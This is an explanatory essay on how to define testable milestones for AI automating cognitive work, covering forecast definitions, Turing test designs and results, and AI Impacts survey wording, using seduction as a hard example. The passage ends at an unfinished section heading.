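# How to define a test for AI automation of cognitive work, with persuasion and seduction as hard examples

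## What a test of automated cognitive work has to specify

Cognitive work is work that people do mainly by thinking and communicating, such as writing software, drafting contracts or negotiating a sale. Many researchers forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most or all of it, and they often call a system that could do so artificial general intelligence (AGI). Every such forecast needs a milestone, which is the event or level of ability being forecast. "General intelligence" is too vague a milestone because two careful observers could disagree about whether the same system had reached it. Forecasters therefore need an operationalisation, which replaces the vague idea with something people can observe and check.

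FutureSearch, a company that sells AI tools for research and forecasting, charted fifteen forecasts in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). Most were by individual researchers, and the chart tracks how each moved between 2023 and April 2026. The comparison depended on a shared definition, and the author chose this one: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". He conceded that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters, and included everyone whose definition he judged close enough.

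Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed the chart in late May 2026, and Frontpage has a copy of the thread. One reader thought the complaints about vague definitions were overblown. He defined AGI as a system that beats people at every task, and his examples included novels, theorems, plumbing and the ability to "seduce someone". Another reader agreed that such a system clearly doesn't exist yet, but asked what would change that judgment. For seduction, the reader asked how often it would have to work and whether it would have to work on everyone.

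### "Most", "humans" and "cost"

FutureSearch's wording drew similar questions, the sharpest of them about the word "most". Anyone can check the claim "most people are male" by counting, but one reader objected that for "most cognitive labor" nobody had said whether to count hours, tasks, economic value or job descriptions. Suppose a company fires 60% of its developers because AI now does their work. AI has taken over most of the company's software development if we count hours or payroll, but not if we count job descriptions, because the job of developer still exists.

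The measures can also give opposite answers. Suppose a firm has 80 assistants on $30,000 a year and 20 partners on $200,000, and an AI system can do everything the assistants do and nothing the partners do. The system covers 80% of the staff, 50% of the job titles and 37.5% of the wage bill. Whether it can do "most" of the firm's work depends on which measure the speaker means.

Using a number instead of "most" doesn't remove the difficulty. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to arrange a bet on a forecast about AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One of them first had to ask whether the 90% referred to individual workers or to types of job, and what would count as "replacing" a worker.

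The next gap is the comparator, meaning the humans whose performance the system must match or beat. Another Hacker News reader pointed out that humans are not interchangeable, and thought language models already replace some workers at the bottom of the labour market. Several readers objected to the opposite extreme, saying that a system better than every human at everything is what people usually mean by superintelligence, a step beyond AGI. Published definitions fall at different points across this range. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) uses a "superhuman coder" as its stand-in for AGI. This system must handle any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company handles, much faster and more cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in every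 mainly non-physical occupation.

The longest argument was about cost. One reader had never seen low cost listed as a requirement for AGI and saw no reason to add it. Another replied that a system 95% as good as an average Harvard graduate would be scientifically interesting at $5 million a year but would change the economy very little, while at $50,000 a year it would change everything quickly. A third noted that many executives already earn about $5 million, so even the expensive version would be worth buying for some jobs. The chart's author agreed that a simulated smart human costing $1 million a day would be a huge deal, but said its effects would differ from those of a cheap one.

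Four scholars at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models already amount to AGI. According to Johnson's account for the university, they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition. That seems right if the question is what a machine can do, but it is the wrong definition for predicting when employers will stop hiring, because employers consider cost. A test should state the price it allows, since existing definitions set different limits. The Forecasting Research Institute lets AGI cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, while FutureSearch requires a lower cost than human labour, so a system at twice the human price could meet the first definition but not the second.

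### The parts of a test

These objections all concern details that a test has left unspecified. A usable test names the task, the success criterion (the rule for whether one attempt counts as a success) and the judge (the person, panel or rule that decides whether an attempt met the criterion). The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the criterion, and the required rate is the success rate a system must reach to pass. The test also specifies the target population, which is the people or tasks on which the system must succeed. Finally, it specifies the comparator and the conditions: how long the system has, through what channel it works, what it may cost, and whether the people involved know they are dealing with a machine.

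Proving a theorem is the easy case among the reader's examples, if someone has stated the theorem in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The table shows the completed form for theorem proving and for seduction.

| Part | Prove one stated theorem | "Seduce someone" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a formal proof of the statement | Unclear: a flirtation, a date, sex and a lasting attachment are different tasks |
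| Success criterion | The checker accepts the proof | Blank: something the other person feels, says or does |
| Judge | The checking program | Blank: the person, an onlooker or a panel |
| Required rate | One accepted proof | Blank |
| Target population | The one theorem | "Someone", which could mean one willing person or anybody at all |
| Comparator | None, unless the claim is "better than mathematicians" | "Humans", with no word on which |
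| Conditions | A time limit and a computing budget | Blank: text, voice or a body; an evening or a year; disclosed as AI or not |

The required rate is so simple for the theorem because failures there are harmless. A system could produce 999 bad proofs and one good one, and the checker would discard the 999; the theorem would be proved all the same, and only the bill would be larger. One success in a thousand romantic approaches would show next to nothing, since a clumsy human who asked a thousand people might do as well. So for seduction the rate carries the whole meaning of the claim, and it means nothing until someone has also named the people approached and the humans to compare with. (Whether seduction is a purely cognitive task in the first place, another reader doubted.)

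The claim that a system "can prove theorems" is harder to test than the claim that it can prove one particular theorem, because the test needs a list of theorems, a share of them that the system must prove, and a decision about whether to include famous open problems. Much of the apparent difference between mathematics and seduction comes from comparing a single theorem with a general skill. A real difference remains in the judging, because a proof-checking program can settle each case even when the list of theorems is long.

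Forecasters have tried to specify every part of a test for AGI. An early version of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the best-known question on the public prediction website Metaculus, required a single system to complete four tasks. It had to score at least 90% on a set of sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile of human students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It also had to explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, and "reliably" pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The system was to be compared with a typical college-educated person. If people disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would decide by majority vote.

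The Metaculus criteria fill in nearly every blank, though "reliably" requires a rate without giving a number. They are precise, but few people care about *Montezuma's Revenge*. FutureSearch's author complained in the Hacker News thread that the big Metaculus question about AGI depended on a video game, and said that people had been arguing about it since at least 2020. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, asks for operationalisations that track something people care about and are also easy to forecast. The Metaculus criteria meet the second requirement better than the first, while "better than humans at everything" tracks something people care about but is hard to forecast.

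### Two meanings of "subjective"

The reader who asked how often seduction would have to work concluded that the goalposts for AGI are subjective. "Subjective" here covers two problems that need separate remedies.

Sometimes the outcome is in another person's mind. Whether a man feels attracted to someone is a fact, but only he has direct access to it, and he may lie about it or later change his mind. Literary quality has the same problem. One Hacker News reader supposed that a Nobel laureate's poem is probably better than a literature student's, but wondered who could rank two laureates. The reader added that the lines your five-year-old scribbles on your birthday card are better than either, to you. Choosing a different percentage for the test wouldn't resolve this, because the ranking depends on who is reading.

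In other cases the outcome is clear and only the threshold is arbitrary. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, gave an example in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She had defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Benchmarks are standard tests of what AI systems can do, so anyone could compute the slowdown without relying on subjective judgment. But there is no deep reason to choose 25% over 10% or 40%, and Cotra herself described the figure as pretty arbitrary.

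An arbitrary threshold is the less serious problem, because people can agree on a number beforehand, or report the result at several numbers and let each reader pick. They can also look for a boundary that nobody has to choose, as Cotra later did. In her terms, a sector reaches adequacy when it would still produce something with every human removed. It reaches parity when removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase its output, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

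When the outcome is in someone's mind, the tester has to choose something observable to measure, such as questionnaire answers or later behavior, and defend the claim that it tracks that outcome. The physical feats that Cotra lists, such as launching an object into space or mining ore, are easier to judge because an alien who had the goal explained to it could tell whether it had happened. A test of "seduce someone" has to specify separately what counts as success, such as the person accepting a second date, and how often the AI must succeed, such as with one person in two or one in ten.

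A milestone can avoid both problems and still go unnoticed. No company will fire its whole technical staff to see what happens to its benchmark scores. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to be hard to spot because nobody will bother to hand the research over to AI systems when they first become barely able to continue it alone.

### Different events, different dates

Forecasters who give different dates may still expect the same future, because they may be defining the event differently. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast (the time within which they think the event is as likely as not to happen). Her own guess is that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, and she thinks parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. She could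 therefore answer "two years" or "five years", depending on which event the questioner meant.

Forecasts on Metaculus show the same effect in a crowd. In 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was November 2027, while the median for a related question about the first "general" AI system was June 2033. Each question had drawn more than 1,700 forecasters. By late July 2026 the site's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032, which narrowed the gap to about four years.

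The forecasters on FutureSearch's chart differ at least as much in what they are dating:

- Nikola Jurkovic, as Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch quotes him, dated AI that can automate more than 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2022.
- Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures group work with an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is close to Cotra's parity, applied to one profession.
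- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can, among other things, write extremely good novels.

Amodei's description names an impressive standard of comparison but doesn't say who would judge the novels. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to turn the description into a claim that events could refute. He inferred that such a system could automate AI research, remote scientific work at most companies and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed to count the prediction as false if AI was obviously capable of none of these by the start of July 2027, and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Readers can compare that figure with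 Anthropic's expectation only if Amodei accepts the inferred definition, which the researcher invited others to correct.

The chart still serves its purpose of showing how each forecaster's view had changed. A change in one person's date is meaningful as long as that person keeps the same event in mind. FutureSearch found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved towards an earlier date, and that finding holds even if the common definition is quite loose. The ranking of forecasters from earliest to latest is much less reliable.

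The chart's labels are also ambiguous about whether the work must be automated or only automatable. The title refers to the time when AI "automates all cognitive labor", and the caption to the time when most of it "will be fully automated", but the definition requires only that most of it be "automatable". Work could become automatable years before it is automated, because employers may be slow to adopt a system that already works. The Effective Altruism Forum post advises anyone who surveys forecasters to say whether they mean the date when something happens or the date when it becomes feasible, and suggests that a good milestone might depend on the AI's abilities alone. Cotra prefers a milestone that also depends on deployment. She described it in an earlier issue of Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems that could keep running and copying itself if every human died, which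 requires companies to have built and deployed the robots and factories. She considers this requirement an advantage because she expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain as soon as they can, and someone who doubts that they will has a real disagreement with her about the future.

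## The Turing test: fooling which judges, and how often

Metaculus included the Turing test among its four tasks for AGI. Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a testable replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. In his original game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. In most modern versions, the interrogator instead tries to tell a machine from a person, and both claim to be human.

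Turing allowed only text because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He didn't want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition. The players may boast about their charms as much as they like, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration. So a machine could win the game without being able to seduce anyone, as long as it could talk about seduction as a person would.

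### Turing's 70%

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This forecast specifies a rate (the machine escapes detection at least 30% of the time), a population of judges (average interrogators) and a duration (five minutes).

Turing probably didn't mean the 30% forecast as a pass mark. He listed it among his beliefs about the future, next to a guess that educated people would be speaking of thinking machines by the end of the century. His criterion was whether the machine fools interrogators as often as the man does, and a machine can meet the forecast without meeting the criterion, or the reverse. If the man fools interrogators 40% of the time, a machine that fools them 30% of the time fulfils the forecast but does worse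 than the man. If the man succeeds only 10% of the time, a machine could match him and still fall far short of the forecast. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) agrees that Turing set no strict threshold, and notes that later writers often treat a detection rate of about two thirds to 70% as one.

Even as a forecast, the sentence doesn't specify how accuracy varies between judges. An average of 70% could mean that every judge has a 70% chance of being right, or that four judges in ten are never fooled and the other six are guessing. Finding out which judges the machine fools would require results for each judge.

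### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known modern version of the Turing test at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in 2025 and published the full study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. They randomly assigned each person to be a judge or a human witness. Each judge chatted with two witnesses on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI system, then had to pick the person.

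The systems were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to rearrange the user's words. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received only a basic prompt (the written instructions a model gets before the conversation) saying they were in a Turing test. In others, they received a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person steeped in internet culture and slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, fifteen-minute conversations and GPT-5 in place of the other OpenAI models. The table gives the results Dolan reports and the judges' accuracy calculated from them.

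| System | Persona prompt | Minutes | Judges chose it as the human | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% | 83% |

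UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* presents these results as the first empirical evidence that a modern AI system can pass the Turing test. Without the persona, whether GPT-4.5 passes depends on the rule. Judges identified it correctly 64% of the time, which is within Turing's 70% limit, but they picked the real person as the human far more often than the model. With the persona, it passes under either rule. The persona, a few lines of instructions written by people, doubled its score. Bergen commented that the models can appear humanlike but may not be able to work out how to do so on their own. A forecaster predicting when AI will first pass therefore has to specify whether the system may have this kind of help.

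The longer conversations did little to help the judges tell the AI from a human. LLaMa scored 56% at both lengths. This is a better comparison than the difference between 73% and 59%, which can't be attributed to the ten extra minutes alone because the model also changed.

### What it means to beat 50%

In this design, the judge must decide which of two witnesses is human, so choosing the machine means rejecting a real person. If judges can't tell the two apart, the machine should be chosen about half the time. The human witness provides the comparison, so no one has to set a separate threshold for how human the machine must seem. Tests in which the judge chats with only one witness lack this comparison. A suspicious judge can call every witness a machine, so a score of 50% means little until we know how often the same judges accept real people as human.

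A score of 73% therefore means that the judges told GPT-4.5 and people apart quite well but attached the labels the wrong way round, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human better than the humans did. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never score above 50%, and that a higher score means the experiment was badly run. This is true if the judges know how people and machines talk, because they could then always do at least as well as random guessing. But real judges may have false beliefs about how people and machines talk, and running the experiment carefully won't correct them. Dolan reports that judges took small typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, and a model can learn to produce both.

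The other complaints by Rahimov and colleagues have more force. Jones and Bergen's participants played eight rounds each, received no bonus for correct answers and took no quiz to check that they had understood the task. They took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, which is a lot for a program that mostly echoes its user. Suppose attentive judges always spotted ELIZA and everyone else guessed at random. Then 46% of the verdicts were guesses, since half of the guesses would be right. If the same share applied to GPT-4.5 without the persona, attentive judges took it for the human only about 24% of the time. They would have been right about 76% of the time, which is above Turing's limit of 70%. But random guessing pulls every score towards 50%, so it can't explain the 73% that GPT-4.5 scored with the persona.

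Rahimov and colleagues also ran their own test, with a quiz and a bonus for both the judge and the human witness whenever the judge was right. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a model about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa in Jones and Bergen's study. When the model was prompted to act human, 22 of 31 judges (71%) identified it correctly after five minutes with both witnesses. In a single two-minute chat with no bonus, only 18 of 41 judges spotted the same model with the same prompt. The procedure clearly matters, but too much changed between the two tests to tell which changes helped the judges. One more mistaken judge in the five-minute test would have brought a tiny model within Turing's 70%, although it would still have won far less than half the time.

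Rahimov and colleagues attribute to Jones and Bergen the rule that a machine passes if its score is not significantly below 50%. This rule is easier to satisfy in a small experiment. A machine that wins three rounds out of ten passes, because a fair coin would give three or fewer heads in ten tosses about one time in six. A machine with the same win rate over 1,000 rounds would clearly fail. The rule needs a minimum number of rounds, or a limit on how far below 50% a passing score can be.

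### Longer tests, with better judges

When the first results came out, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* said they did not count as a pass without stricter conditions. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had already set some. It requires conversations of at least two hours, and all the judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. The judges must do their best to identify the machine, and the human participants must do their best to show that they are human.

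The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, 20% is one person, so a judge counts in the machine's favour if he rates it above any one of the five. The machine therefore passes if five judges rank it last and the other five rank it second to last, each above a different person. In that case, every judge has rated at least four of the five people more human than the machine.

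This rule is stricter than Jones and Bergen's test about who judges and for how long, but much more lenient about how often the machine must succeed. If the judges couldn't tell the machine from the humans at all, each would rank it last one time in six. The rule lets them rank it last half the time, three times as often as chance. In effect, the machine is compared with whichever person each judge finds least convincing. The size of the group also matters. With six humans, 20% is 1.2 people, so the machine would have to beat two of them.

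In February 2025, the median forecast for the question on Metaculus was 4 December 2028. By October, 175 forecasters had answered, and the median was 10 May 2029. Jones and Bergen's first results came out between those two months, but this small group evidently didn't take them as a sign that the stricter pass was any closer.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have had a bet on a similar test since 2002. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the stakes as $20,000, which go to the winner's charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three (one member for each man and a third from the middle ground) picks three judges and three human participants. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for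 two hours, for a total of 24 hours across all judges.

The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must say it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. So it has to do at least as well as the middle human, which is harder than beating the worst of five. But the judges don't have to know anything about AI, and the committee uses its best judgment in choosing them.

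With only three judges, a computer that fools any given judge 30% of the time would fool at least two of them in about 22% of trials, by luck. Kurzweil may call for further sessions before the deadline if he finds the money, and in five independent trials the computer would have about a 70% chance of fooling at least two judges at least once. It would still have to pass the ranking, and each session must contain at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many of them the computer has to win. Repeated attempts were harmless for the theorem, but here they can allow a machine that usually fails to pass.

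The bet runs until the end of 2029. Jones and Bergen's results can't settle it, because the rules require a session overseen by the committee, with two-hour interviews. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. At that time, forecasters gave only a 75% chance that an AI would pass the long, informed, adversarial test by October 2033. These were different groups (525 and 175 people), but the gap makes sense if forecasters think expert judges are harder to fool than whoever the committee picks.

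### How "weakly general" AI came to depend on a video game

Metaculus' question about the first "weakly general" AI also includes a Turing test, along with the pronoun sentences, the SAT and the 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each was meant to stand for a broader ability. The game was famously hard for systems that learn by trial and error, because a player has to get past a long series of traps before scoring anything. A program that explored the whole game within the time allowed would have shown that it could learn an unfamiliar task with little feedback, roughly as a person does.

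The criteria have stayed fixed while interest has shifted to paid work. A company whose system could do a lawyer's job would have no commercial reason to spend weeks getting it through the 24 rooms, and the question can't resolve until somebody does. The question could also resolve because a team built a system for these four tasks that was useless in an office.

The Turing test condition in the list called for a system to pass a test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. According to Rahimov and colleagues, the contest ran from 1991 to 2019, and critics complained that its judges were untrained and made quick decisions. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless rates this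 as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. It is harder for a developer to prepare a system for a judge who is looking for whatever it does badly than for the SAT.

The forecasts may show the drift. Between 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved about nine months later, while the forecasters on FutureSearch's chart who changed their minds moved their dates earlier. The Metaculus crowd may be more sceptical about AI, or it may have come to doubt that anyone will run the tests. We can't tell which from a single date, and this is a problem with using criteria that nobody has a reason to check.

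### Do expert judges repair the test?

An old objection to the Turing test is that it measures the judges. Jones and Bergen's transcripts strongly support this objection, because other researchers have since tried different judges on them and got different results. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had software pick the human conversation in 557 pairs of the longer conversations. The original human judges had been right in 69% of the pairs without a persona and in 40% of those with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how predictable a text would be to a language model, was right in 89% of all pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. The machines would clearly have failed the test if GPTZero had been the judge.

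GPTZero had the advantage of being newer than the models it was judging, and Hager and colleagues warn that the newer judges may have seen those models' writing in training. Yet it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right every time. Claude's accuracy dropped from 96% to 59% when the witness had a persona. Different things fool different judges, so a pass rate depends on both the machine and the set of judges.

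Defenders of the test reply that it needs better judges. Rahimov and colleagues want experienced judges and longer conversations. They would also let the judge set real tasks, such as building a website, with a professional programmer as the human competitor. An expert who keeps probing for weaknesses will not be fooled by slang and a few typing errors. If a machine passes after two hours of such questioning, the judge's gullibility is a poor explanation for the result.

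There is less evidence for this than one might expect. Hager and colleagues report that Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models. But people who say they know a lot are not the experts Metaculus has in mind, and Dolan lists a test of real experts as future work. The evidence for longer conversations is also mixed. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. But having fifteen minutes didn't help judges against LLaMa, and Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between length and accuracy. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly recognised human group discussions 61% of the time, and length had no significant effect.

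If expert judges do turn out to be much harder to fool, using them would solve only half of the problem. They would stop a machine from passing on charm alone, but they would also catch machines for reasons unrelated to ability. Turing saw this difficulty. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think well in a way that no human does. One of his sample answers is a sum that takes about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Whether or not he intended the error, a machine has a better chance of passing if it makes some mistakes. The better the judges are at spotting inhuman speed, knowledge or word choice, the more ability a machine has to hide. Turing replied that we needn't worry about the objection if a machine can play the game well anyway. A pass is therefore informative, but a forecaster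 can learn very little from a failure about whether a machine could do someone's job. Tests that grade the work itself avoid this problem, including some that use Turing's format over several days.

Expert judges are also the wrong population for some purposes. Jones concludes from his results that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Ordinary people are the right judges for that claim. Jones and Bergen's judges may even have been too alert, because they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, while someone flirting with a stranger online has usually had no such warning.

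## Expert surveys and definitions: every task, compared with which people

The Turing test compares a machine with people only at conversation, while the best-known surveys of AI researchers cover all activities at once. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked about two milestones it had defined itself rather than about AGI by name.

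*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the survey wording for two milestones, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member", and "think feasibility, not adoption".

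Full automation of labour is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions about human advantage and feasibility are the same, with "occupations" in place of "tasks".

Both definitions compare machines with "human workers" but don't specify how good those workers are. "Unaided" is also ambiguous. A few lines of human-written instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test, and a respondent could reasonably count such instructions either as aid or as part of the machine.

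### What the jury exclusion removes

The exclusion covers aspects of a task, not whole tasks. Respondents should ignore the fact that courts accept only people as jurors, but the machine must still do the rest of a juror's work, including following testimony and arguing with the other jurors, better than a human would.

Seduction is harder to separate in this way. Some people would turn down any machine, however charming, because they want someone with a body, or someone who could have chosen another person and didn't. Being human is an advantage there, and arguably an intrinsic one, so respondents should ignore it and consider only the conversation and the reading of moods. But a court accepts a juror before the work starts, while in seduction acceptance is the result, so ignoring acceptance leaves nothing that could count as success.

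A tester could avoid this problem by hiding that the suitor is a machine. That would measure the skill, but part of the success would come from deception, and the result wouldn't apply to people who know what they are talking to. The tester could instead recruit only people who don't mind a machine, which is honest but leaves out the people it was most likely to fail with. The AI Impacts wording doesn't specify which test to use. Seduction probably falls partly under the exclusion, but a respondent who excluded all of it, or none of it, wouldn't obviously be misreading the question.

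The exclusion also makes "every task" depend on preferences that can change. If most patients now want a human therapist, a respondent might set that preference aside as an intrinsic human advantage. But if patients later come to prefer the machine, the advantage was never intrinsic. The same doubt applies to sermons and live concerts. "Every task" therefore means every task minus some unlisted exceptions, which each respondent chooses individually.

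A separate survey from 2019, whose text is printed in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead told respondents to ignore "tasks that are legally or culturally restricted to humans". Its example is also jury service, but it excludes the whole task, because of a human rule that a legislature could repeal. The 2019 definition also counts only economically relevant tasks, meaning those in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. Courtship isn't an occupation, so this rules out seduction even without the exclusion for restricted tasks, while selling and fundraising still count.

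### Seventy years between tasks and jobs

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The resulting dates are therefore not the medians of respondents' answers, though people often call them median dates.

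The raw answers show the same gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the median respondent who had to name a number of years until a 50% chance said 20 for all tasks and 70 for all occupations. Other respondents had to give a probability for a fixed date. Their median chance for the next 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. (The mean answer for occupations was about 784,000 years, because a few people typed enormous numbers. That is a good reason not to average the years.)

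AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The dates were 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The table lists them with the dates from the earlier surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
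| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from 1,580 respondents, a response rate of 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in this field.

The gap is odd because it puts high-level machine intelligence before full automation of labor. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, explains that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" broadly enough for any occupation to count as one. On that reading, machines that can do every task can already do every job, so high-level machine intelligence can't come first. The gap also can't come from asking different kinds of people, because AI Impacts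 assigns the questions at random, as Grace describes in *FAQ* (2025).

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if many respondents expected a disruption that would delay progress by decades and noticed that one question rules it out. The former employee doubts that most people read so closely, and that doubt seems right.

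In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have thought about adoption when they read "automation of labour", despite the instruction. Any one respondent could easily have done so, but if this explained the whole gap, the answers would imply a strange future in which employers keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do every job better and for less money.

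The preprint also suggests that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey's list of 39 specific tasks includes folding laundry and wiring a house, but each respondent saw at most a few of the tasks, so many probably saw no physical ones.

"Task" may also suggest something short and well specified, such as drawing a staircase. But an architect's occupation also includes working out what a client wants when the client doesn't know. A researcher could expect machines to manage every short, well-specified task by 2047 and still expect them to take far longer to work out what such a client wants.

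The examples could have reinforced this reading. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind just before they answered. Their most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to their own. For the task question, the former employee proposes checking whether people who happened to get harder tasks gave later dates for every task.

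The best explanation is probably a mixture of the narrow reading of "task" and the examples. Adamczewski's charts fit this fairly well. For 2080 and 2100, the answers on occupations cluster near 0% and near 100%, as they might if people had understood the question in two ways, while the answers on tasks show no such split. But the clusters could also reflect a real disagreement about whether some jobs will ever be automated.

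Another comparison hints that respondents react more to the word "task" or "occupation" than to the rest of the definition. The 2019 survey set a much lower bar than AI Impacts did, requiring AI to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the 2019 survey's 50% date as 2060, and the date for AI Impacts' "every task" question in 2016 as 2061. These dates differ by about a year, while replacing "task" with "occupation" moved the date by about seventy years. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different samples and took place three years apart.

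Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found only one that gave the date for occupations. That article also gave the date for tasks, six others gave only the date for tasks, and the remaining 13 gave neither. He recommends pooling the answers, which produces a 50% date of 2073. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but if the respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is a forecast of neither. It seems better to print both dates with the wording of each question beside them.

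### Concrete tasks, and the rates people attach to them

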